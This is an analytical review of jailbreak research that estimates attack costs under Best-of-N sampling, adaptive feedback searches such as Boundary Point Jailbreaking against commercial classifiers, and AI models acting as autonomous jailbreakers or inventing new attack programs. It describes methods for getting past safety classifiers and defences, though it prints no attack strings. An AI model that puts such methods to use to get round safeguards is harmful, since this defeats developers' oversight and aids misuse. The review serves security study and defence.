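Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the Beta distribution works well over a moderate range. They made 100 attempts at each request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate directly was off by 12.04 points. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, that method predicts that no later attempt will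 succeed, although for many such requests one does.

They also found that which attack works best can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on about 93% of requests and the trained model on about 75%. A company that ranks attacks by their single-attempt success rates could therefore prepare for the wrong one if attackers can try many times.

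Longer extrapolations are less reliable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, as Hughes and colleagues did, often gives poor forecasts and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve has no fixed exponent. In experiments with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. At an exponent of 2, making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of unbroken requests by a factor of 100.

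Biroli's explanation is that extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. A model built on this idea and fitted to 100 attempts predicted the share of requests left unbroken at larger numbers of attempts, up to 10,000, to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential fall. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests, because once an attacker has broken almost all of them, the curve follows the hardest one left.

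Biroli tested only small open-weight models and mostly added noise inside the model rather than changing the text, so the exponents probably don't carry over to leading commercial systems. But a rising exponent would help explain why the earlier forecasts were too low for the weakest models. If rising exponents are common, a developer who extrapolates from a short test with a fixed exponent will overestimate the work factor.

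### Forecasting rare behaviours

AI companies face a similar problem of scale when they test a model before release. They may try a few thousand queries, while customers will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment would be. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model has refused every time so far. They then extrapolated from the ten queries with the highest p, assuming that −log p for the most dangerous of n queries falls as a power of n.

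Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous query in 100 succeeds one time in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds one time in a thousand. The value of −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability of success, has halved from 6 to 3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will succeed about 3% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore warn of a serious problem at 100 times the scale, even if the model refused every query in the test.

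When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst-case risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to be useful when the probabilities range over many factors of ten. But to reduce computation, they mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They also assumed that the test queries and later queries came from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

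The forecasts depend heavily on where the queries come from. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to toxic prompts from real users and tried to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment with ten billion will include about 100. Someone who invents a new jailbreak deliberately produces a rare kind of input, so these forecasts are probably a better guide to accidents and casual misuse than to determined attackers.

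### Attempts that are not independent

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they differ in a way that affects the result. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 recorded attempts in an early version of their experiment amounted to little more than one, because they had sent the same text 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.001, an attacker whose 1,000 attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones has about a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% that 1,000 independent attempts would give.

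A defender can make attempts less independent. When a model judges a request in the course of answering it, its verdict may vary, so each attempt gives the attacker a new chance. A separate classifier with its randomness switched off always gives the same verdict on the same text, so resending the text doesn't help, and the attacker has to change it enough to alter the verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the safety check from the answer for this reason, though they didn't measure how much the separate check would cost or how many harmless requests it would block.

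### Requests that may never break

Under the Beta law, the unbroken share eventually approaches zero, and Hughes and colleagues suggested that Best-of-N might in time break any request. But if p is exactly zero for a share z of requests, the curve levels off:

unbroken share = z + (1 − z) × C × N^(−a)

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 unaltered harmful requests to each of five small models, 10,000 times per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% on a single attempt to 74.0% over all 10,000. On Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to only 17.9%, so more than four-fifths of the requests got no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

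After 10,000 failures, p for those requests could plausibly still be as high as about 0.0003, so this doesn't prove that it was zero. The size of the test limits the conclusion, as it did with FAR.AI's failed searches.

Developers can measure much smaller probabilities on their own models. Angell and colleagues altered a copy of a model to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the copy, then corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to produce each answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

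The same method showed that p depends heavily on wording. For one request, about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer was five in a trillion. The most successful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.15%. At $0.01 an attempt, the average cost of a harmful answer fell from about $2 billion to about $7. An estimate as small as five in a trillion must be very rough, but even if it is wrong by a factor of 1,000, rewording can still make a seemingly unbreakable request cheap to break.

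### Recognising a success

An attacker who makes thousands of attempts also has to find the useful answer among thousands of replies, and a crude automatic check isn't good enough for that. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to an old open-weight model, Llama 2, 100 times each. The attack success rate was 100% when they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 50% when another model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. In Biroli's experiments, human reviewers agreed with one automated judge on only 14% of the answers it had flagged as harmful from one of the models.

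Checking these false successes can cost more than the attempts. Suppose p is 0.001 and another 1% of replies look right but are wrong. The attacker then gets ten false successes for every real one, and has to examine 11 promising answers on average to find one that works. If each takes an expert ten minutes at $60 an hour, the checking costs $110, while the attempts cost $10. More attempts don't improve the ratio, because false successes increase in proportion to real ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an imperfect checker therefore limits the accuracy of repeated sampling, however much computing power is available.

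How hard it is to check an answer depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a program that breaks into a computer can run each candidate on a test machine to see whether it works. Software tests can be wrong, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found for ordinary programming tasks, but they are cheap and can run in parallel alongside the attempts. Someone who wants a method for making a chemical or biological weapon may need days in a laboratory to check one answer, and a wrong answer could be dangerous. Cheap repeated attempts therefore probably reduce the work factor much more for cyberattacks than for chemical or biological weapons, unless the attacker already has the expertise to recognise a correct answer.

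## Automated search that learns from each response

An attacker who can learn from each failure can succeed in far fewer attempts. A Best-of-N attacker chooses each attempt without learning from earlier ones, so the thousandth is chosen the same way as the first. An adaptive search is an automated search that uses the target's earlier responses to choose its next attempt.

Suppose a lock opens with a combination of 20 parts, each with 10 options. If an attacker can test only whole combinations, the search may take all 10^20 tries, or about three million years at a million tries a second. If the attacker can test each part alone, each part takes at most 10 tries, so the whole search takes at most 20 × 10 = 200.

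Feedback also reduces what a designer gains from a longer combination. Adding a 21st part makes the blind search 10 times longer but adds only 10 tries to the search with feedback. Saltzer and Schroeder's designer could keep ahead of faster computers by adding letters to the password, but that hardly helps against an attacker who can test one letter at a time.

The benefit of feedback depends on how much the attacker learns from each reply. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the remaining possibilities. Picking out one combination in 10^20 takes about 66.4 bits, so even an attacker with ideal questions needs at least 67 replies. But a reply carries a full bit only if yes and no are equally likely. If one attempt in 1,000 gets through, the average reply carries about 0.011 bits. An attacker who guesses whole combinations of the lock learns almost nothing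 from each "no", because that reply was almost certain.

Requests to a language model don't divide neatly into 20 independent parts, because a word that helps in one sentence may do nothing in another. A real search therefore falls between the two extremes, at a point that depends largely on what the attacker can see.

### What an attacker can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals and compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker sees only what the system returns. Some black-box attackers get numerical scores with the reply, such as a classifier's confidence that a request is harmful. If that confidence falls from 99% to 97%, the last change probably helped, even though the classifier still blocked the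 request. Others get only the finished reply, which from a classifier may be just "blocked" or "allowed".

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but a company that sells access to its model over the internet decides what customers see. Defenders hoped that hiding gradients and scores would reduce attackers to something like blind guessing. This hope was reasonable because a strong classifier blocks nearly every early attempt, so the attacker can't tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. The evidence also supported it for about a year after Anthropic announced its classifiers in February 2025, since the few publicly reported successes against them depended on human effort.

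The automated attacks of 2023 and 2024 mostly needed richer feedback. A well-known white-box attack from 2023 used gradients, and Nasr and colleagues estimated that it took 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker without white-box access to a commercial model could develop such a string on an open-weight model and hope that it would transfer, or also work on the commercial one. Other attacks relied on scores, or used one language model to write requests and revise them in response to the target's refusals. The title of one 2023 paper on model-written attacks advertised success "in twenty queries". These methods worked against undefended models and weak defences, but Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that they were slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans.

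### Feedback against recent models

Model-written attacks still sometimes succeed. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests across ten categories, including fraud and cybersecurity. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

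| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with feedback (the stronger of two methods) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, without feedback | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Against Opus 4.8, the search with feedback succeeded about 50 times as often as the fixed disguises. That ratio exaggerates the value of feedback, because one attempt with feedback can involve many messages to the target, while a disguised request is a single message. A fairer comparison is the share of requests on which each method worked. Franco tried six disguises on each request and got 80 successes against Opus 4.8, so the disguises worked on at most 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the search. Most of the search's successes came within the first one or two revisions, which suggests that the first rounds of feedback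 help most.

Fable 5.1 is an exception. A single persuasive rewording worked on it nearly as often as the full search, so feedback added little. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer model to write the attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

Feedback can also mislead a search. A search that keeps whatever scores well can exploit the scorer's mistakes, as participants in Anthropic's first bounty exercise did. In Franco's experiment, an automatic scorer guided each search, and the judges reviewed the results afterwards. For the weaker of the two feedback methods, they confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the scorer had flagged against Opus 4.8.

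### Twelve defences retested

Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, which measures the effort required of an attacker who never adjusts. Nasr and colleagues, a team drawn mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

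Three of the defences add instructions to the text the model reads. Standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three. Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against one and 100% of the time against the other two. Three of four separate filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

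The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The search beat one of them, MELON, 76% of the time without any knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret lowered the success rate, but not nearly enough to make the defence reliable.

These results are strong evidence against trusting a defence that has faced only old attacks, but weaker evidence about safeguards against misuse. Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack a model working for someone else. The team also gave the search the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service might hide.

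The percentages aren't work factors either. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and wrote that they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure, in the way that good encryption does, if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for a research paper that claims a defence is robust. But a company that only wants to stop attackers with $1,000 to spend may still care whether those 24 hours cost $500 or $50,000.

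People remained better than the automated search. The team ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who between them succeeded in every scenario in a selected comparison, while the search succeeded in 69%. Some of that lead must come from the number of participants, since the comparison sets their combined results against a single search. But in October 2025 a company could still reasonably think that an attacker who saw only "blocked" or "allowed" would need a talented person.

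### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which undermined this view. The paper describes an automated search that learns at most one bit from each query, namely whether the classifier blocked it. The search found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems then available. Xander Davies, who helped develop it, had predicted two months earlier in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks would grow more complex.

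The technical paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), describes the two tests, which took place in November 2025 and concerned biological misuse. One targeted the Anthropic classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other targeted the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The team then graded the models' answers to questions that the search had not used, based on whether the answers contained specific technical details. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

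| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score on unseen questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

With basic further prompting, the scores against Anthropic's system rose to 68% on average and 80.4% for the best try. The averages leave out queries that returned no text, so they somewhat overstate how productive each query was. Even so, Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. In the 2025 public challenge, participants found only one universal jailbreak against an earlier version of the classifiers.

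A query cost about a twentieth of a cent against Anthropic and about half that against OpenAI, presumably because the company returns little or no text when it blocks a request. At these prices, forcing an attacker to make half a million attempts adds only a few hundred dollars to the cost of the attack.

Davies and colleagues also ran the search against a simple classifier they had built from a small OpenAI model. The search succeeded after about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while random guessing never succeeded, so feedback made the difference rather than the number of attempts. Breaking the commercial classifiers took more than 20 times as many queries, but the search was still not expensive.

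### What the $330 leaves out

The $330 doesn't include the cost of inventing the method, which UK AISI reports took months of research and development by a team that had spent two years breaking safeguards for a living. The institute withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the method. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. Davies and colleagues also watched experienced engineers try to build it from the public paper, and concluded that an outsider would need to do substantial further research. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries, and few such attackers could have done this work in early 2026.

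The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. The search triggers so many blocks that the company would probably have stopped it on ordinary accounts long before the 660,000th query. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. The $330 excludes the cost of replacing banned accounts, which might be an attacker's largest expense.

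The search was not fully automatic either. It defeated the classifiers, but the team used a human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals. The institute considers overcoming refusals much easier than defeating the classifiers. It still takes some skill or access to someone else's work, and stronger refusal training would make it harder. The team also didn't test the method on classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot at random. That randomness would make each reply less informative.

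The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and each reproduced it and developed specific countermeasures. The published prices therefore describe the systems of November 2025, and the same search may not cost $330 today. Davies and colleagues argue that no single repair can remove the problem, because the method exploits something basic about classifiers rather than one gap. They may be right, but a countermeasure could still raise the price of a search a hundredfold without removing the problem.

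Anthropic described a newer generation of classifiers in January 2026. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had the same kind of evidence for the earlier classifiers before an automated search defeated them.

### Developers' own searches

Developers can run automated searches too, with more computing power and better feedback than outsiders have. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks before it released the model. At an assumed $1 an hour, that computing would cost more than $700,000, over 2,000 times the institute's bill for Anthropic's classifiers.

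The best jailbreak from this effort let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, compared with 83% when OpenAI switched off the blocking. After further repairs, the model completed none with the same jailbreak. But the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of their own testing, often within hours. As they worked, they could see the classifiers' verdicts, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and the written reasoning of the model that enforced it. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

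The testers had unusual skill as well as good feedback, so their results don't by themselves show that good feedback beats computing power. An equally skilled outsider would probably need many more hours than they did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point. Much of the company's internal red-teaming of Astra used the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, which OpenAI writes makes jailbreaks easier to find than they would be from only the responses an outsider sees.

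Good feedback doesn't guarantee success, however. Four private red-teaming firms learned which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked each request, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that gave help with attacks on software, and the company then worked to block those jailbreaks. OpenAI puts one part of this effort at 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make attackers "spend considerable time and effort" to find them.

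### Fixed and marginal cost

Whether $330 or several months of research is the better measure of an attack depends on how often someone will use the method. Developing it is a fixed cost, F, which somebody pays once. Running it has a marginal cost, m, which the attacker pays each time. The total cost of n runs is F + nm, and dividing by n gives the average:

average cost = F/n + m

Nobody has published the development cost of Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Suppose development took six researcher-months at $15,000 each, so that F = $90,000, and that each run costs m = $330.

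| Runs | Share of fixed cost per run | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90,000 | $90,330 |
| 100 | $900 | $1,230 |
| 1,000 | $90 | $420 |

The average falls quickly at first and then levels off, since it can't go below the $330 cost of each run. The two parts are equal after about 273 runs (90,000/330). A defender raises the average more by making the method harder to develop before that point, and by making each run more expensive after it.

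A run here is a search against a new system, or against an old one after a repair. Each successful run produces a universal jailbreak, so an attacker doesn't need a new run for every harmful question. Someone who wants help with one project from one model may need only one run, while a criminal business that sells jailbreaks for every major model and replaces them after each repair might need hundreds.

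The average cost per run can give a misleading margin, because somebody has to pay the fixed cost before the first run. An attacker with $5,000 who starts from nothing faces a margin of about 18 ($90,330/$5,000), however little later runs would cost. If someone else publishes or leaks a working program, the same attacker needs only $330 for a run, and the margin drops to 0.07. If the published paper and some expert help cut the development work to one month, the first run costs $15,330, and the margin is about 3.

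The formula also assumes that the method keeps working. If a company counters each method after ten runs and the attacker has to spend another $90,000 to develop the next one, the average never falls below $9,330. So a defender can keep the average high by countering each method sooner, even if every run is cheap. But the fixed cost may fall below $90,000, because AI systems can now do part of the programming and research involved.

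### Human hours and query bills

The $330 cost of an automated search can't be meaningfully compared with the 3,700 hours that people spent on Anthropic's public challenge, partly because the two attacks faced different versions of the classifiers and different questions. Pricing the human effort at $60 an hour would give $222,000, nearly 700 times the cost of the search, but that ratio isn't a valid measure of how much cheaper automation is.

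The 3,700 hours include most of the thinking, since participants had to come up with ideas, try them, and abandon the ones that failed. The automated attack's developers did that thinking beforehand, and the $330 query bill doesn't include it. The $330 is therefore a marginal cost, while the 3,700 hours combine one-time work and per-attack work in unknown proportions.

The search saved labour, but there is no sign that it needed fewer attempts than the participants in the challenge. It sent 660,000 queries, and they held more than 300,000 chats. The two totals may be closer than they look, because a chat can contain several messages.

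A fairer comparison is between the full cost of the automated method and what an expert would charge for the same number of jailbreaks. The institute's expert took about seven hours to break one well-defended system. At $60 an hour, that is $420, the same as the average cost of the automated search after 1,000 runs. On these assumptions, an attacker who can hire such an expert saves nothing by developing the automated method for fewer than 1,000 jailbreaks. If stronger safeguards raised the expert's time to 100 hours, or $6,000, while a run still cost $330, the method would pay for itself after 16 runs.

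The expert's seven hours also exclude the years it took to become that skilled. Very few people have the skill, and most of them wouldn't sell it at any price to someone who wants a biological weapon. Anyone who has a working program can use it for that purpose and copy it for free.

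## AI systems as attackers

Anyone can copy a finished attack program for free, but the skilled work behind an attack has traditionally needed a person every time. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that cost is the main brake on cybercriminals, and divides attacks by how their total cost C grows with the number of targets N. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets costs very little extra:

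C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Spam is a scalable attack, meaning that its cost grows more slowly than the number of targets. In a non-scalable attack, cost is proportional to the number of targets because the attacker has to put effort into each one, for instance by researching a victim before writing to them. Herley introduced the distinction in 2010, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, to help explain why most internet users escape harm even if they neglect basic precautions. An attack that takes work on each person only pays if that person is unusually valuable, so most people never face one.

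A universal jailbreak is close to scalable, but one that works on only a single request isn't, because the next request needs fresh work. AI systems can now do much of the work of conversing with the target, running a red-teaming campaign, and inventing new attack methods, all of which used to need skilled people.

### Conversing with the target

A human jailbreaker often works through conversation, reading each reply and deciding what to write next. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this unsupervised. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests,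 for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages. Three models graded the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply at any point, so the figure describes someone who can try every attacker on every target and keep the best result. Individual replies got the top score far less often, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. These percentages understate the success of whole conversations, because some attackers stopped once they had succeeded.

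The targets also differed in how well they resisted. Across all four attackers, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only two of the 70 requests, compared with 23 for Llama 3.1 70B, 43 for GPT-4o and 63 for DeepSeek-V3. The 97% figure therefore greatly overstates how often the attacks succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet.

As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy, or confused the two roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after it had succeeded. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which made it more useful to someone who wanted complete instructions.

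People still wrote the attackers' instructions, but no one had to read the replies or write the next message. Hagendorff and colleagues refined the instructions through extensive testing and included advice on persuasion and handling refusals. When they gave the attackers only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacks didn't appear to succeed. The attackers also mostly used the strategies in their instructions. So people had to supply their expertise only once, in a set of instructions that served all 2,520 conversations, much as one expert's combinations served for every model in FAR.AI's tests.

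Good instructions alone weren't enough either. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, received the same instructions and got a top score from only four of 900 replies. In another test, the team added a fixed safety reminder to every message the targets received, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with only five of 900 messages. That is a large drop, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the reminder. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that do well in such tests often fail against an attacker who can adapt.

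Someone also still has to judge the answers. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of them for accuracy but couldn't check them all. A high harm score means the instructions looked detailed and usable, but they may not work.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer targets are harder to jailbreak, though not immune. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used open-weight attacker models with about 30 billion parameters, run on local hardware without a human expert. No method succeeded in more than 9% of attempts overall against Anthropic's recent models. The newest of these, Fable 5.1, was tested against a newer attacker, so it is hard to tell how much of its result was due to the attacker and how much to the target.

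### The gap in ability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to separate the two effects. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four methods in which one model writes attacks on another. For each pair, they used 50 harmful requests, usually with up to 25 attempts at each, and kept the success rate of the best method. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

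An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two scores. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve after converting each percentage to log-odds:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

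On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. The numbers 1.73 and −0.79 are medians across the targets. When an attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero, which gives a success rate of about 31%.

The table applies the formula to invented scores.

| Case | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 70% | 17% |
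| Only the attacker improves | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Only the target improves | 60% | 86% | 4% |
| Both improve | 80% | 86% | 18% |

If attackers and targets improve at the same pace, the success rate of attacks hardly changes. But a model that a company released last year stays the same while new attackers appear, so the predicted success rate of attacks on it rises from 17% to 54% unless the company strengthens its safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

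The curve predicts that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve, because human ability stays roughly fixed. Panfilov and colleagues assumed a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. By their formula, that person would succeed on about 30% of requests against a target that scores 90%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%.

That forecast probably underestimates human attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, though they had unusually good feedback. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything people do. A person can reuse a weakness found on one request for the next, while these methods start over with each request.

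The exam score is also a crude measure of how well a target resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. When Panfilov and colleagues excluded those four, the targets' scores explained 83% of the variation in vulnerability. In the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of a public competition, general ability explained only about a tenth. The two results may be compatible, because Panfilov's targets ranged from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and a relationship that is obvious across such a wide range can disappear among models of similar ability. The curve is therefore more useful for comparing models that differ widely in ability than for judging which of two leading models is safer.

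An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its exam scores in the social sciences than with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers draw on an understanding of people and persuasion, though exam scores can't show this directly.

### Models trained to attack

Measures of general ability also don't capture the effect of training a model specifically to attack. When Panfilov and colleagues wrote, models trained this way often did poorly against newer targets. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI, which trained an attacker and several defenders against each other. The attacker earned rewards for valid successes, and the defenders for resisting attacks while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. The training used about as much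 compute as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this type.

The team compared attackers at prompt injection, or hijacking a model through planted instructions, using scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. GPT-5.5, which hadn't been through this training, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could test attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the people. In the comparison that Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025, people still did better than the automated search.

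Some of the gain comes from using feedback well. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker with no special training the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could revise its work. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

GPT-Red replaces much of the trial and error that a human red-teamer does, and it worked on targets and in settings that weren't part of its training. But the results mostly concern prompt injection, so they can't be used to estimate what GPT-Red would cost to use against a classifier that guards biological information. In training, it often had access to numerical likelihoods that a company might hide from customers. Very few attackers could pay for a training run on this scale, although anyone who obtained a copy of the finished model would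 avoid that cost. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its own models to resist attacks.

### Running a campaign

In a red-teaming campaign, someone has to write attacks, choose which methods to try on which requests, set up the software, run the tests and sort the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that does most of this work. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and writes up the findings. According to the paper's subtitle, this cuts the time needed "from weeks to hours". All three authors work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform the agent runs on.

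The evidence is a single test of Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The test covered 68 harmful or discriminatory goals, with 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials. It took about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

The paper gives the attack success rate as 85%, but it classes only 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, and an attacker would care about that lower rate of 59.5%. Another 20 attacks were partial successes and 253 were refusals. The 85% probably counts every attack that produced a "finding" of any severity, since 573 findings out of 674 attacks is 85%. If so, 152 findings must have come from refusals, and the platform rated the same number of findings as low severity.

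The time saving is also uncertain. Dheekonda and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison with expert operators, so the "weeks" are their own account of how people usually work. They also acknowledge that the test took three hours because it used only a few of the available methods, and that a full assessment takes days. Cutting three working weeks to three working days would be a fivefold reduction, which is useful but much smaller than the one in the subtitle.

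Checking the results can take longer than producing them. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 573 findings, the review would take 19 hours, more than six times as long as the test. Dheekonda and colleagues note that automatic graders can overstate severity or mistake a partial answer for a jailbreak, so the platform lets people correct the grades. People still decide what to test and which risks are acceptable. A criminal can skip the report and the severity ratings, but still has to find the answers that work.

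### Inventing new attacks

Agents that run attack campaigns choose from methods that people have already devised. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents tried to improve on existing methods by writing new programs that search for attacks. The research team gave the agents more than 30 published programs of this kind, the results of each, and a script that tested new programs under a fixed computing budget. An agent would read the earlier results, write a new program, test it and try again.

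One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for classifying text as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent 100 rounds developing programs to get one harmful request past it. The best program then got 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the safeguard, compared with just under 48% for the best earlier method. A second, independent run reached 75%, so the gain was probably not due to chance.

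Every program had the same computing budget for each request, so the success rates can be converted into relative costs. At a success rate of 47.5%, an attacker uses an average of 2.1 budgets for each request that gets through (1/0.475). At 80%, the average is 1.25, so by this measure the agent cut the marginal cost by about 40%. It may have cut the fixed cost by more, because it did research that would otherwise have taken people's time.

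The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained by its developers to resist prompt injection. The agents developed their programs on three smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to make a model produce random text. The best programs then succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning. So the agents had found search programs that were better in general, not just a weakness in one model.

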